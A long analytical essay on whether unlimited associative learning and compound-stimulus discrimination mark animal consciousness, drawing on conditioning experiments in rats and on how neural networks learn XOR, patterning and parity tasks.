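- Unified perception: the animal can learn about an open-ended range of new compounds, and it perceives each one as a single thing.

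If a compound cue is any stimulus with several features, almost any animal capable of conditioning can learn about one, because nearly every natural stimulus has several features. Even a tone has a pitch and a loudness. The animal need not learn about all the features, since a bird that learned only about yellow would still avoid wasps. Yet the 2019 and 2020 definitions, taken literally, allow this reading of "compound", and Birch seems to adopt it when he counts a spoken name as a compound of speech sounds and a picture as a compound of shapes and colours.

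Ginsburg and Jablonka need something stronger to separate UAL from limited associative learning, the simpler kind from which they think it evolved. Browning and Veit describe limited learning as restricted to noncompound stimuli. But in *Living and Experiencing*, a reply to critics, Jablonka and Ginsburg accept that limited learning already let animals distinguish images made up of many parts. They argue that it did not allow context-sensitive discrimination.

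Some context-sensitive discriminations are harder than others. Times Higher Education's review of *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* explains a compound pattern as "X in context A but not in context B". An animal can learn this by adding the values of the separate cues, with A as a good sign and B as a bad one. Adding fails only if another stimulus, Y, has the opposite outcomes in the same two contexts, which makes the task a biconditional discrimination.

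Bronfman and colleagues' example of non-elemental learning, A−, B−, AB+, has the same weakness. It is positive patterning, so a single threshold unit can solve it. The unit also meets the requirement not to respond to the parts, since neither cue alone turns it on. The strictest-sounding wording therefore admits a learner that only sums its inputs.

They may have had a harder task in mind. They describe A and B as negatively reinforced, which could mean that something unpleasant follows each cue, not just that no food arrives. If the empty chamber is neutral and A and B each have a negative value, their sum is also negative, so adding their values cannot make AB attractive. A threshold unit can still sort A, B and AB correctly, but only by classing the empty chamber with A and B. To use this task as evidence of configural learning, an experimenter would have to check how the animal responds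 when neither cue is present.

Negative patterning and the biconditional discrimination are better tests of non-additive learning, but an animal can pass them without perceiving the compound as one object. It may only have an extra cue for the combination or, in negative patterning, it may lose elements when the two cues compete for attention.

It is also unclear whether every animal on the UAL list has passed a test this strong. In their 2016 survey, Bronfman and colleagues list non-elemental learning for arthropods and vertebrates, but only "perceptual fusion" for molluscs, the group that includes octopuses. Birch objects that Ginsburg and Jablonka's book also counts abilities such as navigation and number learning as proxies for UAL, although it is unclear how they relate to it.

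A task that depends on how features are arranged comes closer to testing binding. Suppose that food follows a display of a red square and a blue circle, but not a display of a red circle and a blue square. Both displays contain red, blue, a square and a circle, so a learner that receives only a list of the features present cannot tell them apart, however it combines those features.

The problem can become very easy if the input also includes location. If the red shape is always on the left, the learner needs only one positive weight, for a square on the left. The experimenter can remove this shortcut by swapping the sides at random. The left shape is then a red square or a blue circle when food follows, and a red circle or a blue square when it does not. This is another biconditional discrimination, so a learner with location-specific inputs and a way of solving biconditional problems can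 pass. What we can learn about binding from an arrangement test therefore depends on what the animal's senses already keep separate.

Tasks that depend on temporal order allow similar shortcuts. If food follows a light then a tone, but not the reverse order, an animal can succeed by remembering only which stimulus came last.

Jablonka and Ginsburg's phrase "differently organized" suggests a test of arrangement, but their 2025 example is apples that differ in colour, form, texture and smell. An animal could tell a red apple from a green one by colour alone. Testing for arrangement would require apples with the same features in different places or combinations, such as a red apple with a green patch and a green apple with a red patch, with equal amounts of each colour.

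The theory ultimately requires unified perception, because binding is one of its hallmarks of consciousness. This reading combines claims about range and unity.

A learner can respond to an open-ended range of compounds without anything like perception. A threshold unit with 20 weights responds to all of the more than a million combinations of 20 features, including those it was not trained on. The requirement is harder to meet if the learner must also be able to learn any assignment of outcomes to combinations. Two features have four combinations, which can be divided into rewarded and unrewarded in 16 ways. A threshold unit can learn 14 of these assignments, all except XOR and its opposite. With four features, it can learn only 1,882 of 65,536. So a learner that only sums weighted features can respond to many compounds but learn only a small fraction of the possible assignments. A network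 with enough hidden units can represent all of them, but this does not show that it perceives each compound as one thing.

Unity is harder to test because the only behavioural sign of binding that Birch and colleagues give is discrimination between complex patterns. An animal may be able to discriminate between patterns without perceiving each as a unified object.

Bronfman and colleagues also write that UAL requires binding "by definition". If binding is part of the definition, an experimenter cannot establish that an animal has UAL from its success on hard discriminations without also knowing that it binds features. Bronfman and colleagues could instead infer binding from the discriminations, as they must if UAL is to be a useful marker. But then they have to show that an animal could not solve the discriminations without binding features. In 2020, they offered only a sentence on this point.

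They could reply that compound learning is only one part of UAL, and that it is the whole package that indicates consciousness. Birch, too, stresses the difference between showing the components separately and showing them together. But the 2020 paper linked binding specifically to compound stimuli, so the rest of the package did not make up for a weak argument about them. In 2025, Jablonka and Ginsburg add that building new learning on old learning also points to unified perception. It is hard to see why it would if the cues were simple, since an animal could learn that a light predicts a tone and the tone predicts food without combining features into an object.

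### The architecture behind the criterion

Bronfman and colleagues make a fuller case for binding in their model of the system that they think produces UAL. Its units are functions, not necessarily separate places in the brain, and one structure can perform several of them. Suppose that an animal finds a black, round, hard ball and then receives food. The model works as follows:

1. Receptors and simple sensory units respond to the separate features of the ball.
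2. A sensory integrating unit combines the features into a compound. It draws on memory to send predictions down to the simpler units, and they send up whatever the predictions missed.
3. The food activates a reinforcing unit, which takes the animal's bodily state into account. Water has more value to a thirsty animal, for instance.
4. An association unit compares the reward with what the animal expected. The prediction error strengthens the link between the sensory integrating unit and a motor unit that organises the response.
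5. A memory unit stores a trace of the pattern, which prepares the response for the next time the ball appears.

The same units operate when an animal learns about its own actions, but the process starts with a movement. The model leaves out some features that the authors think real brains have, such as further levels at which a compound becomes part of a larger one.

Bronfman and colleagues have a good reason to include some kind of sensory integration, since a response can depend on a combination of features only if information about them meets somewhere. But the inputs to a single threshold unit also meet, at the output, without forming any separate representation of the compound. Non-additive problems need more than this, though adding one unit for the combination can be enough. Bronfman and colleagues make the stronger claim, based on other research on perception, that binding requires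 many levels of processing, each making the percept more specific. Their argument supports the need for a place where signals combine, but it assumes that the result has to be a unified percept.

The sensory integrating unit works by predictive coding, in which higher levels of the brain continually predict the signals coming from lower levels, and the lower levels pass up the errors. Bronfman and colleagues include predictive coding because prediction error governs associative learning, as blocking shows. But the error that explains blocking concerns the reward, and in Rescorla and Wagner's model it is a single number. Predictive coding needs errors about sensory features at several levels, and Rescorla and Wagner's model accounts for blocking without them. Bronfman and colleagues themselves write that peripheral circuits can implement blocking. Evidence for reward prediction is therefore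 not evidence for two-way sensory prediction.

Jablonka and Ginsburg give a better reason in 2025. They argue that an animal faces too many possibilities to learn effectively from incoming signals alone, so it needs prior expectations to narrow them down. This may well be true, since animals often have to learn from a few encounters. But evolution or earlier learning could build expectations into the connections, so that they need not be sent down from higher levels. ResNet-50 classifies an image in one pass from input to output, with no predictions sent back, although it needed far more labelled examples than an animal would get. The 2025 argument makes predictive coding a plausible way to learn about compounds, but doesn't show that it is the only way. Jablonka and Ginsburg say that they assume the two-way, or re-entrant, connections among the main subsystems.

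The authors require a memory system dedicated to compounds, in addition to the storage that any learning needs. They argue that predictive coding needs stored patterns to make predictions, so their argument for this requirement is only as strong as the case for predictive coding. In an artificial network, the weights that process a compound also store what the network has learned about it. The authors allow for similar overlap in animals, noting that ins' mushroom bodies recognise and remember compound smells through connections among sensory, integrating and value signals.

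They identify dedicated memory structures in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods, the animals they credit with UAL, but this anatomical evidence does not show that UAL requires those structures. They also report related structures in annelids and flatworms, where researchers have found no UAL. The structures could still be necessary without being sufficient. Zacks and Jablonka complicate the model further by suggesting that, in early vertebrates, the counterpart of the hippocampus both stored memories of events and integrated information from other systems.

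The association unit has that second role in the original model. There is an argument for part of what this unit does, since an animal that learns from prediction error needs some way to compare expected and actual rewards. But a single output unit can make this comparison under the delta rule, so the need for it does not show that there is a central place where perception, memory, value and action meet. Jablonka and Ginsburg state in 2025 that they assume such a place. Zacks and Jablonka compare it to the global neuronal workspace, a proposed brain-wide network that makes information conscious by sharing it among specialised systems. They add that neither theory treats this hub as the "seat of consciousness", because consciousness depends on the interactions of the whole system.

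In their reply to critics, Jablonka and Ginsburg connect the hub directly to compound perception, arguing that an animal cannot unify and differentiate compound stimuli without interactions among different senses, memory and evaluation. This is easier to accept for a compound that spans several senses, such as a buzzing, black-and-yellow object, than for one within a single sense, such as a striped object. An animal has to evaluate the stripes to learn whether they mean food, but it may not have to evaluate them to see them as a pattern.

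Jablonka and Ginsburg acknowledge that it is fair to ask how rich the integration between senses has to be, but leave the question open. Zacks and Jablonka propose that an animal has enough integration if it shows UAL. This gives experimenters something to measure, but it also means they cannot use UAL as independent evidence that an animal has crossed some threshold of integration. By the same standard, an artificial network that passed every behavioural test of UAL would be integrated enough, unless there were some reason other than its behaviour to treat it differently from an animal.

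## How a hidden layer learns a combination

A network with a small hidden layer can solve problems that no weighted sum can. The smallest such networks have so few weights that a reader can check each one by hand and see how the network handles a compound. The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* uses a network with two hidden units to compute XOR:

output = relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2 · relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

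Here x₁ is 1 if cue A is present and 0 if it is absent, x₂ is defined the same way for cue B, and relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

| A | B | Sum unit: relu(x₁ + x₂) | Pair unit: relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The sum unit adds the cues. The pair unit is zero unless both cues are present, and for these four inputs it equals the product x₁x₂. The network therefore computes x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which matches the unique-cue theory's solution to negative patterning. But the theory has to assume the extra cue, while the network uses an ordinary unit with adjustable weights in its place.

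The pair unit acts as a multiplier only when each cue is fully on or fully off. If the tone is twice as loud and there is no light (x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0), the pair unit still gives 1, and the output drops to 0. This happens because the unit's activation is the amount by which the total input exceeds 1, whichever cues supply it. If a third cue had the same weight, the unit would respond to any two of the three. A unit may therefore appear to detect one particular compound when it responds to any sufficiently large total input.

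### How training finds the weights

The weights above solve the task, but a network also needs a way to find them. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analyzed what networks without hidden units cannot do. They also pointed out that a large enough hidden layer can recode the inputs to make any task solvable. At the time, there was no learning rule for hidden units as dependable as the one for a single layer.

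In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams presented backpropagation, which is not guaranteed to succeed but usually did in their simulations. They followed it with a short *Nature* paper, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently developed similar methods.

A single training step shows how backpropagation assigns error to a hidden unit. Suppose that A and B each connect to the output and to one hidden rectified linear unit, all with weights of 1. The hidden unit has a constant input, or bias, of −1, so it responds only when A and B appear together. Its weight to the output is −1, but the task requires −2. The compound AB therefore produces an output of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 when the target is 0, an error of −1.

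With a learning rate of 0.1, the delta rule lowers the direct weights to 0.9 and the hidden unit's output weight to −1.1. Backpropagation calculates the hidden unit's error by multiplying the output error by the unit's old output weight, which gives (−1) × (−1) = 1. For a curved activation function, it also multiplies by the slope of the curve. The positive result means more activity in the hidden unit would have reduced the output error, so the unit's incoming weights rise to 1.1 and its bias to −0.9. If AB appears again, the hidden unit gives 1.3 and the output is 1.8 − 1.43 = 0.37, much closer to the target.

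This step also has an unwanted effect, because the hidden unit now gives 0.2 in response to A alone, which lowers the output for A to 0.9 − 0.22 = 0.68. If an A trial comes next, the output error is 0.32 and the hidden unit's error is 0.32 × (−1.1), or about −0.35. The resulting changes reduce the unit's response to A from 0.2 to 0.13. Compound trials strengthen the unit's response in general and single-cue trials weaken its response to each cue alone, so training on both makes the unit selective for the pair.

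Training can fail if all the hidden units start with identical weights. They then receive the same error on every trial and change in the same way, so they stay identical. If the cues have no direct connections to the output, these units together can do no more than a single unit could. The output can then only rise or only fall as the weighted sum of the cues increases, but to solve XOR it must rise for one cue and fall again for two. Rumelhart and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with small random weights.

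Even when its weights start out random, a network tends to output about 0.5 for every input early in training. The targets for the four inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so 0.5 is the constant answer with the smallest squared error. Separate weights for A and B cannot improve on it, because half the trials with A have a target of 1, and so do half the trials without A. The same is true of B. *Deep feedforward networks*, a set of study notes, gives the best linear fit to XOR as a weight of zero for each input and a constant of 1/2. A layer of smooth hidden units with small weights behaves almost like a weighted sum, so at first the network can do little to reduce its error except adjust the constant.

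This early phase also occurs outside XOR. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, proved that deep linear networks with bias terms learn the best constant answer first, provided the training data are symmetrical enough. (In a linear network, each unit passes on its weighted sum unchanged.) They found the same phase in nonlinear networks that classified images. People who spent three days learning a hierarchy of categories also made early errors that suggested they were relying on how common each answer was. This similarity in errors does not show that people and networks learn by the same mechanism.

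The drift towards 0.5 depends on the trial with neither cue. If training consists only of A+, B+ and AB− in equal numbers, the best constant output is 2/3. A weighted sum can do much better by using the context as a cue, as in the previous solution with strengths of 2, −1 and −1.

### What trained networks actually build

A network can learn XOR without a unit for the compound. Rumelhart and colleagues describe a network with one hidden unit and direct connections from the cues to the output, which solved the problem after 558 passes through the four inputs. The output unit had a bias of 6.3 and a weight of −4.2 from each cue, so it was on with one cue and off with two. This is the context solution again, and the bias and direct weights alone would also turn the output on when no cue is present.

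The hidden unit corrected this flaw. It came on only when both cues were absent, and its weight of −9.4 then turned the output off. With the weights that Rumelhart and colleagues report, the network's output is about 0.10 with no cue, 0.88 with either cue alone and 0.11 with both. (They used targets of 0.1 and 0.9 because a logistic unit cannot quite reach 0 or 1.) The network behaves almost exactly like the one worked by hand, although its hidden unit detects a different condition.

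They also trained networks on parity, an extension of XOR in which the answer is 1 if an odd number of inputs are on. One network with four inputs and four hidden units solved it after 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 patterns. The number of active hidden units depended only on how many inputs were off, not on which ones. This is a good way to solve parity, but it discards information about which inputs were on, which an animal would need to recognise a particular compound.

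In hundreds of training runs on XOR, Rumelhart and colleagues found two that got stuck, both in networks with two hidden units and no direct connections. These networks answered correctly when neither cue was present and when one of the cues was present alone, but answered 0.5 whenever the other cue was present. After 6,587 presentations of each pattern, further training only made the weights larger. A higher learning rate allowed the network to escape this state.

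The hidden layer is unnecessary if a unit's activity can fall as well as rise as its net input increases. *Connectionism and Classical Conditioning* (Dawson, 2008) discusses such a unit, called a value unit, which is most active when its net input is near a preferred value. If that value is 1 and each cue has a weight of 1, a single value unit solves XOR, because one cue gives a net input of 1, while no cues give 0 and two give 2. It can also solve the biconditional discrimination (AC+, BD+, AD−, BC−), one of the clearest tests of non-additive learning, by counting how many of A and D are present. If A and D have weights of 1 and B and C have weights of 0, the rewarded pairs each give 1, while AD gives 2 and BC gives 0.

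### What could train hidden units in an animal

Backpropagation sends each hidden unit an error that depends on the weights in later layers, and it is not clear how a brain would do this. Psychologists who built layered networks to explain conditioning proposed substitutes.

James Kehoe's 1988 network used the unconditioned stimulus as the target for both the hidden units and the output unit, so all of them learned to predict it. He wanted to explain why rabbits that have learned to respond to one cue learn about a second cue faster. In the network, training on the first cue leaves a strong connection from a hidden unit to the output, so the second cue only has to become connected to that hidden unit.

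The same shortcut makes negative patterning harder to learn. On an AB− trial, no unconditioned stimulus arrives, so the target for every hidden unit is zero. Training therefore penalizes any hidden unit that responds to the pair, even though the network needs such a unit to suppress its output. The network has to rely on differences between hidden units that arise in some other way. Backpropagation avoids the problem because a hidden unit with a negative output weight receives an error opposite in sign to the output error.

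In 1992, Nestor Schmajuk and James DiCarlo used a version of backpropagation in a model where cues can become associated with the outcome directly or through hidden units that represent combinations of cues. They proposed that the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory and navigation, supplies the error signals that train the hidden units. An animal without a working hippocampus would still have the direct associations, so it should learn about single cues but have trouble with negative patterning.

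The lesion evidence gives this prediction little support. *Intact negative patterning in rats* (2000) reports that rats could still perform negative patterning after damage to the fornix, a bundle of fibres that connects the hippocampus to other regions. Damage to the perirhinal and postrhinal cortex, which carry sensory information to the hippocampus, did not prevent it either. Damage to the hippocampus or fornix reliably impairs spatial learning, but earlier experiments on negative patterning had given conflicting results. Some of the apparent impairments may not have been caused by difficulty learning combinations. For instance, a rat that presses the lever too much after surgery will also press it too much during the unrewarded compound.

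The hippocampus may still take part in the learning. In *Transient Decline in Hippocampal Theta Activity* (2013), experimenters recorded theta, a brain rhythm, in six rats learning negative patterning and six learning a simple discrimination. Theta declined temporarily while rats were learning negative patterning. This shows that hippocampal activity varies with learning, but only a lesion can show whether the learning depends on that activity.

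In 2001, Randall O'Reilly and Jerry Rudy proposed an account that fits the lesion results better, in which the brain has two systems for learning about combinations. The cortex changes its connections slightly on each trial, partly in response to error, so it develops units for combinations only if a task requires them over many trials. The hippocampus stores the features of an event together after a single experience, whether or not a task requires it. It activates only a small fraction of its cells at once, so even similar events involve largely different cells and interfere little with each other.

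On this account, rats with hippocampal damage can learn negative patterning because hundreds of trials give the cortex time to learn it. They should have more trouble learning a combination quickly and without reward. For example, rats shocked as soon as they enter a chamber later show little fear of it if it was new to them, but more if they had explored it the day before. O'Reilly and Rudy propose that the hippocampus stores the chamber's features as a whole during the exploration. Consistent with this, hippocampal damage removes the benefit of exploring.

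Their theory was partly an attempt to reconcile existing lesion results, so fitting those results supports it less than a successful new prediction would. It is also hard to refute with negative patterning, because an intact hippocampus might help with a task that the cortex can learn alone. But it distinguishes learning a hard discrimination over many trials from remembering which features occurred together on a single occasion, two abilities that the compound-stimulus criterion tends to conflate. The rats in Lin and colleagues' experiment showed something closer to the second ability when they remembered pairs of lights and sounds that no task had required them to combine.

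### Hidden units that group compounds by outcome

Robert Honey, James Close and T. C. E. Lin proposed a network that learns without backpropagation. A connection grows stronger when the units at both ends are active together, a rule psychologists call Hebbian learning. The units for food and no food also send signals back to the hidden layer, so the outcome of a trial helps determine which hidden units learn from it.

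Robinson, George and Heinke (2019) simulated this proposal in *A Computational Implementation of a Hebbian Learning Network*. Their learning rule changes a weight in proportion to y(x − w), where y is the hidden unit's activity, x is the input and w is the weight. Each weight settles at the fraction of the hidden unit's active trials on which that input was present. If a hidden unit is equally active when a sound occurs in chamber A and when it occurs in chamber C, its weight from the sound approaches 1 and its weights from the two chambers each approach 0.5.

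The model was designed for experiments in which rats learned two biconditional discriminations at once. In chambers A and C, food followed sound w but not sound x, while in chambers B and D it followed x but not w. The experimenters then shocked the rats in chamber A, with no sounds, but not in B. The rats later showed more fear in C than in D. They could not have connected A with C through a simple memory of food, because food was equally likely in all four chambers.

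This happens in the network because A and C share hidden units. When w occurs in chamber A, the food unit adds to the activity of one particular hidden unit. When w occurs in C, the same sound and food activate that unit again, so it becomes connected to C as well. A shock in A then becomes associated with units that C also activates.

Another experiment tested whether the rats had grouped the chambers. Some rats had to learn the opposite outcome for every combination of chamber and sound, and others for only half of the combinations. The rats given the partial reversal had less to relearn but learned more slowly. In the network, reversing everything leaves A and C paired, so only the connections from the hidden units to the outcomes have to change. A partial reversal breaks up the pairs, so the hidden layer has to reorganise.

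Robinson and colleagues reproduced the results of four such experiments, but only by adjusting the model's settings, and some results appeared only within a narrow range of settings. The rats' behaviour is more informative than the model's fit, because a theory with a separate unique cue for each pair of chamber and sound does not explain why fear of A would spread to C. *Application of Connectionist Models to Animal Learning* likewise reports animal results that conflict with how some multilayer networks solve XOR-like problems, and recommends changing the models to group stimuli that share an outcome.

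If rats have something like these hidden units, the units do not represent compounds as the rats perceived them. A unit shared by A and C responds to two different combinations because they signal the same outcome. This helps the rat apply what it learns about one combination to the other, but it differs from binding the features of one object.

Andrew Delamater and colleagues varied the food rewards in a negative patterning task. Two groups of rats received food after a visual stimulus alone and after a sound alone, but not when the two occurred together. In one group, each stimulus always led to its own distinctively flavoured food, while in the other, either food could follow either stimulus. The rats with a separate food for each stimulus learned faster and ended up performing better.

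Delamater interprets the result with his 2012 multilayer network, which has hidden units that combine information from different senses. But a simpler network would also benefit from having two foods. One output unit could predict the food that follows the light, with a weight of 1 for the light and −1 for the sound, and another could do the reverse for the other food. Each unit is active for its own stimulus but not for the compound, and neither needs a hidden layer to learn this. If the rat responds whenever it expects either food, it has solved negative patterning. The two output units then act as a hidden layer, and the two foods give each of them its own target. The experiment therefore shows that outcomes can help an animal keep stimuli apart, but not that the animal has a unit for their combination.

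Delamater and colleagues suggest that the combining units might correspond to the retrosplenial cortex, an area at the back of the brain that David Bucci and others had linked to integrating the senses. *When is the Rat Retrosplenial Cortex Required for Stimulus Integration?* presents evidence that this area is not necessary for basic negative patterning. In the last three sessions, rats with damage to the area pressed the lever an average of 27.7 times for the tone or light alone and 11.8 times for the two together. Control rats averaged 29.8 and 14.4.

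### Do networks and animals find the same tasks hard?

A network could solve every task an animal can and still be a poor model of how the animal learns. A further test is whether the network masters the tasks in the same order as the animal and makes similar errors along the way.

The control rats' early errors look additive. In the first three sessions they pressed an average of 30.2 times for the compound and 26.4 times for its parts. The two averages were nearly equal over the next three sessions, and from then on the rats pressed less for the compound. This would happen if direct associations developed before the rats learned anything about the combination. But the initial difference is less than four presses, with standard errors of about two for each average, so it is not strong evidence. A network that begins by outputting 0.5 for every input would not show this difference.

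*SSCC TD* describes a 2008 experiment by Harris, Livesey, Gharaei and Westbrook in which rats learned positive patterning much faster than negative patterning. They also learned negative patterning better than other rats learned a biconditional discrimination. A network with a hidden layer should also learn positive patterning fastest, because a single threshold unit can solve it.

It is less obvious why the biconditional discrimination should be harder than negative patterning. The unique-cue theory uses four extra cues for it, but a network with direct connections needs only one hidden unit, for AC. If A and C have weights of −0.5, B and D have weights of 0.5 and the hidden unit has a weight of 2, the rewarded pairs both give 1 and the unrewarded pairs both give 0. One unit for a combination is therefore enough to solve either task. The biconditional discrimination may be harder because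 of how learning begins. In negative patterning, a learner can make some progress by giving the context a positive weight and each cue a negative one, whereas in the biconditional discrimination no change to the weight of a single cue or the context helps.

Choi, McDaniel and Busemeyer (1993), in *Incorporating prior biases in network models of conceptual rule learning*, compared several models with human results from an experiment by Salatas and Bourne. People sorted shapes into two categories by a rule about two features, such as large and triangular. They knew which features mattered but had to work out the rule, and they continued until they gave 12 correct answers in a row. The table gives the average number of errors before that point for people and for a backpropagation network with one hidden layer.

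| Items in the category | Solvable by a weighted sum? | People's errors | Network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | Yes | 2.67 | 2.56 |
| At least one feature | Yes | 3.33 | 4.52 |
| The first feature without the second | Yes | 12.67 | 5.09 |
| Anything except both features | Yes | 13.75 | 10.72 |
| Exactly one feature (XOR) | No | 18.17 | 18.18 |
| Anything except the first without the second | Yes | 20.08 | 9.64 |
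| Neither feature | Yes | 21.42 | 4.72 |
| Both features or neither | No | 27.25 | 15.13 |

The network matched people almost perfectly on XOR and on the rule that requires both features, but poorly on the other rules. Overall, it accounted for only 18% of the variation in people's errors. The two hardest rules for the network were the two that a weighted sum cannot solve. People, however, made more errors on the "neither feature" rule, which a weighted sum can solve, than on XOR. They also found "both features or neither" much harder than XOR, even though the two rules divide the items into the same groups and differ only in which group is the category.

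Choi and colleagues suspected that people start with expectations, for instance that an item with both features belongs in the category. They built such expectations into the starting weights of three models. The best of these, ALCOVE, classifies items by their similarity to examples and learns which features to attend to. It accounted for 69% of the variation without the expectations and fitted the data almost perfectly with them. The backpropagation network improved only moderately. A learner's expectations can therefore matter as much as whether a rule is linearly separable, at least for people who, unlike rats in a conditioning chamber, have been told to look for a rule.

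The number of trials is a weaker basis for comparing networks with rats. Yves Chauvin found that networks needed an average of about 245 presentations to learn XOR with two hidden units and about 120 with 32. With eight hidden units, they needed about 450 on average at a learning rate of 0.1 but only 68 at a rate of 0.75. The rats in *Transient Decline in Hippocampal Theta Activity* had 120 trials in each session, and the control rats in the retrosplenial experiment took more than six sessions to begin responding clearly less to the compound. A modeller can make a network faster or slower than a rat by changing one number, so trial counts are informative only for comparing tasks at the same settings.

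In *Connectionist Models of Discrimination Learning*, Willson (2001) trained multilayer networks on positive and negative patterning and concluded that they give a plausible account of how animals learn these tasks. She evaluated one network, considered where it fell short, and moved on to another type until the results approximately matched the animals' behaviour. This is a reasonable way to find out which kinds of network could produce the behaviour. To find out which kind an animal resembles, experimenters also have to test it with stimuli to which the candidate networks would respond differently, because networks with a unit for the compound, a unit for the empty chamber or a count of the cues can all learn negative patterning.

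## When deep networks learn the combination and when they settle for the parts

A network that learns negative patterning from a tone and a light has only one pair of cues to consider. Most real scenes contain many features, so a learner also has to find out which ones matter. With 100 features there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples. Gradient descent finds the right combination quickly if the individual features give some clue to the answer, but needs many more examples if they don't. If one feature predicts the outcome fairly well by itself, the network may never learn the combination.

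### Combinations whose parts give no clue

The problem is easiest to see if each input is +1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent. In this coding, Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, writes XOR as

y = −x₁x₂

so the target y is +1 when the two inputs differ and −1 when they match. When the four cases are equally common, neither input predicts the target alone, so the averages of x₁y and x₂y are both zero. The same average is zero for every irrelevant feature. If all the weights start at zero, the delta rule's average first changes are proportional to these numbers, so they do nothing to distinguish the two inputs that matter from the rest.

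Parity tasks can also include irrelevant inputs, so that only k inputs out of d matter. The target is the product of the relevant inputs, so changing any one of them reverses the answer. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that a learner gets no partial credit for a nearly correct guess about which inputs matter. If three inputs matter and the learner picks two of them plus an irrelevant one, the product of its picks has zero correlation with the target, just as it would if all three were wrong.

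Most natural combinations are easier to learn than this. If the target is +1 only when two features are both present, each feature's product with the target averages 0.5, so a network can start by learning the parts. The stung bird has the same advantage, because each wasp-like feature makes a sting more likely.

Even in negative patterning, each cue is somewhat correlated with food in a conditioning chamber, because the four cases are not equally common. Suppose that neither cue is present half the time, and that A alone, B alone and AB each take up a sixth of the time. Food then follows half of A's appearances, but only a quarter of the time when A is absent. The best weighted sum predicts 0.2 for neither cue, 0.4 for either cue alone and 0.6 for the compound. A learner that began with this sum would at first respond most to the compound, as the rats in the retrosplenial experiment appeared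 to do in their first three sessions.

### How training finds them anyway

A hidden layer can find a pair like the one in XOR because its random starting weights make some units respond slightly more to one input value than to another. Take a rectified linear unit with a positive output weight and a small positive weight from x₂. It is active slightly more often when x₂ is +1. The target is then the opposite of x₁, so backpropagation lowers the unit's weight from x₁. Once that weight is negative, the unit is active more often when x₁ is −1. The target then equals x₂, so the weight from x₂ rises. Each change strengthens the other, until the unit responds mainly when x₂ is present without x₁.

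The clue gets fainter as irrelevant inputs are added. With d inputs of similar weight, any one of them shifts the unit's activity by only about 1/√d, so the clue is a correlation of about that size. Detecting a correlation of size c takes roughly 1/c² examples, so a pair takes about d. For parity over k inputs, the product of the other k − 1 inputs has to affect the unit's activity, which weakens the clue to about d^(−(k−1)/2) and raises the number of examples to about d^(k−1). With 100 inputs, a pair takes about a hundred examples, a triple ten thousand and a set of four a million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

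Proofs support this rough calculation. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) gives d^(k−1) as a lower bound for methods that learn from averages over many examples, and notes that a variant of gradient descent matches it up to logarithmic factors. For XOR, Glasgow proved that ordinary gradient descent needs only about d examples, times a power of log d, when it trains both layers of a two-layer network together. At first the hidden units develop almost independently. The units that happen to align with the pair then gain larger output weights, which makes them grow even faster.

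Glasgow's inputs are either fully on or fully off, whereas a real tone may be barely audible. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) extends the result to inputs that vary continuously, so some examples fall almost on the border between the two answers. Training still takes about d examples. Because of the borderline examples, the guaranteed average error shrinks extremely slowly as d grows, but the trained network is very likely to classify any example away from the border correctly.

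Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parity, with up to 30 inputs of which two, three or four mattered. For each kind of network and each version of the task, at least a fifth of the runs succeeded at some learning rate. In most cases, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. The weights from the relevant inputs had been growing all along, without yet affecting accuracy. If the networks had been searching at random, some of a million runs should have succeeded unusually early, but none did. For one idealised network, they proved that the error rate stays at or above 49% for nearly all of the training time.

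So a learner that shows no improvement at a hard discrimination may still be making progress. If animals learn similarly, this matters for the UAL theory, because an experimenter who stops after a fixed number of sessions could wrongly conclude that a species cannot learn about compounds.

The examples contain plenty of information, so the difficulty comes from the learning method. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong answers, so 20 examples are usually enough to identify the right triple among 161,700. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a program can solve parity exactly by treating the examples as a system of equations. A method that uses only averages needs exponentially many measurements, or exponentially precise ones, to learn an arbitrary parity, because each measurement tests only a small share of the 2^d possibilities.

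Parity can be hard to learn even when the relevant inputs are fixed in advance. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) studies such cases, including parity over all d inputs. Standard training still fails once d is moderately large, although a network with four hidden units learned parity over four inputs in the 1980s. Learning about compounds is therefore "open-ended" only in a limited sense. A learner that relies on averaged errors can acquire a great many combinations, but mostly small ones or ones whose parts are informative on their own.

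### Reweighting features and changing them

A network can also learn XOR without changing its hidden layer. If the hidden layer is large and random, some units already respond more to one combination than to others, and training only has to adjust the output weights. Very wide networks, and those with large starting weights, behave much like this even when training can change every weight, because each weight changes very little.

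A network with d inputs needs more examples when its hidden features stay nearly fixed. Glasgow contrasts the roughly d² examples needed in that case with the roughly d needed when the features change. With 1,000 inputs, that is about a million examples instead of about a thousand. A learner with fixed features has to work out how much each of the roughly d²/2 possible pairs of inputs counts, whereas a network that changes its features can concentrate on the relevant pair.

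A network with fixed features responds distinctively to a compound before training, and training only gives that response a value. Unique-cue theory makes the same assumption about animals. When the features change, training creates much of the response to the compound. Both kinds of network can solve negative patterning, so an experimenter would have to distinguish them by comparing the hidden layer's responses before and after training, or by training a new output on the same pair for a different reward. The new training should go faster than the original if the network has built units for the pair, but a fixed hidden layer would give no such advantage.

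### When a single cue is nearly good enough

Deep networks tend to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the answer, which is called simplicity bias. When that feature works in training but fails elsewhere, researchers call the result shortcut learning. A network may learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. One cause is gradient starvation, in which little error is left to drive learning about other features once the network has learned the easy one.

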